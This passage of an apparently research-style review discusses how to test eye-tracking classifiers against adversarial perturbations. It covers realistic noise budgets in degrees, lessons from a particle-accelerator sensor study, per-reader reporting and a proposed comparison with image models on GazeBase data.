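The proposal adds attacks designed for motion sensors, Wi-Fi, radar, skeleton data and reinforcement learning, but none for eye tracking. Kurniawan and colleagues also describe separate adaptive attacks for each type of defence, so they do not treat the package as sufficient.

A common package would make gaze results much easier to compare. However, the smoothness rule weakens the attack, so a classifier will look more robust than under plain AutoAttack. The rule is justified only if the real sensor noise is also smooth.

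### A sensor test at a particle accelerator

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) is the best example to follow when testing a gaze classifier. It describes attacks on a convolutional network that helps operators at the Large Hadron Collider position a bent crystal. At the right angle, the crystal steers stray particles into an absorber. Two sensors record particle losses as the crystal turns, and the network classifies each stretch of the two signals as "channeling" (the crystal is aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or "no channeling".

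They set the budget from noise in normal recordings. Changes in the beam affect both sensors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately, so the perturbation of sensor $c$ at time $t$ has two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c})$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of that sensor's signal in the window. The attacker chooses $u_t$, which both sensors share, and $v_{t,c}$, which is separate for each sensor. $u_t$ and $v_{t,c}$ must each stay between −1 and 1.

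The deployed software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros to reach a fixed length. An attack that changes the rescaled values can produce inputs that no recording could. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Changing the 0 to 0.1 would make the mean nonzero, but rescaled values always have a mean of 0. Fink and colleagues avoided this by using PGD to change the original signal and including the rescaling in the attack.

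Before the attack, the network classified 93.9% of the 296 tested windows correctly. The table gives the share of windows whose predicted class the attack failed to change. The last column counts only perturbations that were possible and still worked in the deployed software.

| Attack | As the attack software reported it | After checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full software and noise model | 79.4% | 79.4% |
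| Rescaled input, one budget for every value | 9.5% | 76.7% |

Most successes of an ordinary attack on the network's input disappeared when they were checked. Without that check, the classifier would have seemed almost defenceless. The 79.4% figure is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might find more failures. Another software package running PGD with the same settings reported 83.8%, so at least one of the two missed some failures.

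Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on fresh PGD examples. Resistance to the attack rose from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the budget. Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window. This fits the EEG evidence that adversarial training does little harm to clean accuracy when data are scarce. However, Fink and colleagues tested the network with PGD, the same attack they used for training.

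Operators watch a series of overlapping windows, so a wrong answer on one window may not matter. Fink and colleagues therefore looked for a single perturbation that would fool the classifier on many windows in a row. On one recording, the perturbation changed the answer from "channeling" to "partial well" across the targeted windows (190 to 205), which could make an operator miss the correct angle. This result shows that a lasting error is possible, but not how common such errors are.

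Steil and colleagues' gaze classifier took a majority vote over 30-second windows that started half a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 98% of their data. An attacker altering the gaze stream would need one perturbation that fools the classifier on most windows. Attacking each window's features separately could require the same eye movement to differ between overlapping windows.

### A budget in degrees

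A gaze budget needs separate limits for shifts that many samples share and for jitter that differs at each sample. Commercial trackers commonly have an error of about one degree. In the headset recordings described earlier, estimates from the newer gaze-estimation software typically jumped 0.20 degrees between samples. If the jitter is independent at each sample, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees in each coordinate, so a limit of 0.2 degrees covers about 95% of the jitter.

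Following the accelerator study, a test could allow

$$\delta_t = b + r_t, \qquad |b| \le 1^\circ, \quad |r_t| \le 0.2^\circ$$

in each coordinate, where $b$ is the same for the whole window and $r_t$ can change at every sample. A network that receives only eye velocity would not notice $b$, because a constant shift cancels out when the software subtracts one position from the next.

A plain L-infinity budget of one degree would be far too large. The attacker could shift the samples before a saccade one degree forward and those after it one degree back, removing a two-degree jump, which is about the size of a typical saccade in reading. With $r_t$ limited to 0.2 degrees, the same shifts remove 0.4 degrees. That could still nearly hide a half-degree saccade, so even this budget may erase details that identify a person.

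The next step is to convert degrees into the classifier's units. *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* describes each eye's direction as an arrow of length one with three components, each rescaled to between −1 and 1. If the eyes turn up to 20 degrees to either side, a 0.2-degree turn near the centre changes the horizontal component by 0.01, and a one-degree turn changes it by 0.05. A budget of 0.1, which is common in research on signals, would therefore allow a turn of two degrees. Changing the three components independently would also give arrows of the wrong length, which no tracker would output, so the attack should change the two angles and recompute the components.

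The reading recordings are harder to convert, because Steil and colleagues did not calibrate the tracker. Positions from 0 to 1 are therefore probably places in the camera's picture of the eye, and the span of 100 degrees assumed in earlier examples would not apply. The pupil gives a rough scale:

1. The largest pupil diameter in the data is about 134 pixels. Pupils rarely exceed 8 millimetres, so one millimetre is about 17 pixels.
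2. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, a common size for such cameras, it covers about 38 millimetres.
3. The pupil lies about 10 millimetres in front of the point around which the eye turns, so a turn of one degree moves it by 0.17 millimetres, or 0.0046 of the picture's width.

On this scale, the fixation radius of 0.05 is about 11 degrees, or about 7 degrees if the largest pupil was really 5 millimetres wide. Either way, one detected "fixation" could contain several real fixations with ordinary reading saccades between them. The move of 0.11 that erased a fixation in the earlier example would be about 24 degrees, more than a hundred times the jitter limit. Attacks within realistic tracker error may therefore affect this classifier much less than the attacks on its features did.

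Hagestedt and colleagues suggest testing detectors that use velocity instead. They may be easier to fool. At 250 samples a second, moving two neighbouring samples 0.2 degrees each in opposite directions adds 100 degrees per second, well above the threshold of about 30 that these detectors often use. Real jitter would also make them detect false saccades, so the software usually smooths the signal first, and the attack has to take that smoothing into account.

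### Reporting results by person

Hagestedt and colleagues tested on about 600 samples per reader for each of three document types, or 36,000 samples across 20 readers. If these were independent, an accuracy of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way. But overlapping windows from one reader are nearly identical. If accuracy under attack varies between readers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval is about nine points either way. Kurniawan and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and separate people for training and testing, but their proposed split of one activity dataset leaves two people for testing.

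*Déjà Vu?* (2025), which predicts from eye movements whether someone is reading a text for the second time, is a better template. It reports results separately for new readers, new texts, and both together, with intervals of about three points either way. Tests of gaze classifiers should report accuracy under attack in the same way.

### A matched experiment

Two public datasets are large enough for a proper comparison with images. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026) surveys many others that cover reading alone.

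| Dataset | People | Recordings | Samples per second | Tasks | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GazeBase | 322 | 12,334 | 1,000 | 7 | 37 months |
| GazeBaseVR | 407 | 5,020 | 250 | 5 | 26 months |

The classifier could predict which of the five GazeBaseVR tasks a person is doing, such as reading or watching a video. Unlike identities, these classes also apply to people outside the training set. All the data should come from the first round of recordings. *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking* found that networks trained to identify people in that round were as little as 1.78% accurate 26 months later. Such a drop could be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

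Suppose 300 people are used for training and 107 for testing, and each of their recordings supplies six windows of five seconds. The training set then has 9,000 windows. One eye's horizontal and vertical positions give 2,500 values per window, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The experiment would compare four models:

- **A neural gaze model.** Eye Know You Too, or EKYT, is a convolutional network for identifying people that takes five seconds of eye velocity as input. It would need a new final layer for the five tasks.
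- **A feature-based gaze model.** An SVM and a random forest would use fixation and saccade features from the same 30 seconds. For a fair comparison, EKYT's six answers for those 30 seconds should be combined.
- **An image model of equal training size.** A two-dimensional version of the same network would learn five CIFAR-10 classes from 9,000 photographs.
- **An image model with repeated sources.** It would learn from 1,500 photographs, each cropped in six ways, because the gaze windows come from just 1,500 recordings.

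The number of people in the training data also needs to vary. In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) trained EKYT on a private dataset. EKYT's equal error rate fell from 1.59% with 250 people to 0.08% with 6,747. Between those sizes, however, it rose from 0.10% with 3,000 people to 0.42% with 4,000, so each condition needs several training runs.

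Every attack also needs a random-noise control. Randomly adding or subtracting the full perturbation budget at each value produces noise with the same L-infinity and L2 size as an FGSM perturbation under that budget. If this noise lowers accuracy as much as the attack does, the classifier is sensitive to noise in general.

The random-noise control also lets the tester compare gaze results, measured in degrees, with image results, measured in pixel values. For each network, the tester finds the smallest attack that halves its accuracy and the amount of random noise that does the same, then divides the noise by the attack size to get a ratio with no units. For a linear classifier with equal weights, this ratio would be about √d, where d is the number of input values. That is 50 for the gaze windows and 55 for the images.

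| Image finding | Result that would support it on gaze | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny perturbations suffice | Accuracy collapses within the tracker-error budget, but random noise does little | Accuracy holds under every attack, with no sign of masking |
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | PGD does more damage than FGSM at the same budget | They do equal damage even after PGD has converged |
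| Examples fool other models | Examples fool networks trained on other people more often than noise does | They do no better than noise |
| Adversarial training helps but lowers clean accuracy | New people gain protection, and clean accuracy falls | New people gain no protection, or clean accuracy does not fall |
| Other defences fall to adaptive attacks | A filter or detector stops PGD but not an attack designed for it | It withstands serious attempts by several teams |
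| Certificates cover only small changes, at a cost | The certified limit is below tracker error, or accuracy drops sharply | The limit covers tracker error at little cost |

The fourth row can't be interpreted without the image models. If adversarial training raises clean accuracy on both gaze and the small image sets, the cause is probably a shortage of data. If it raises accuracy only on gaze, the cause is more likely to be something about eye movements or the people who make them. Repeating the experiment on GazeBase at 1,000, 500 and 250 samples a second would then show how much the sampling rate matters.
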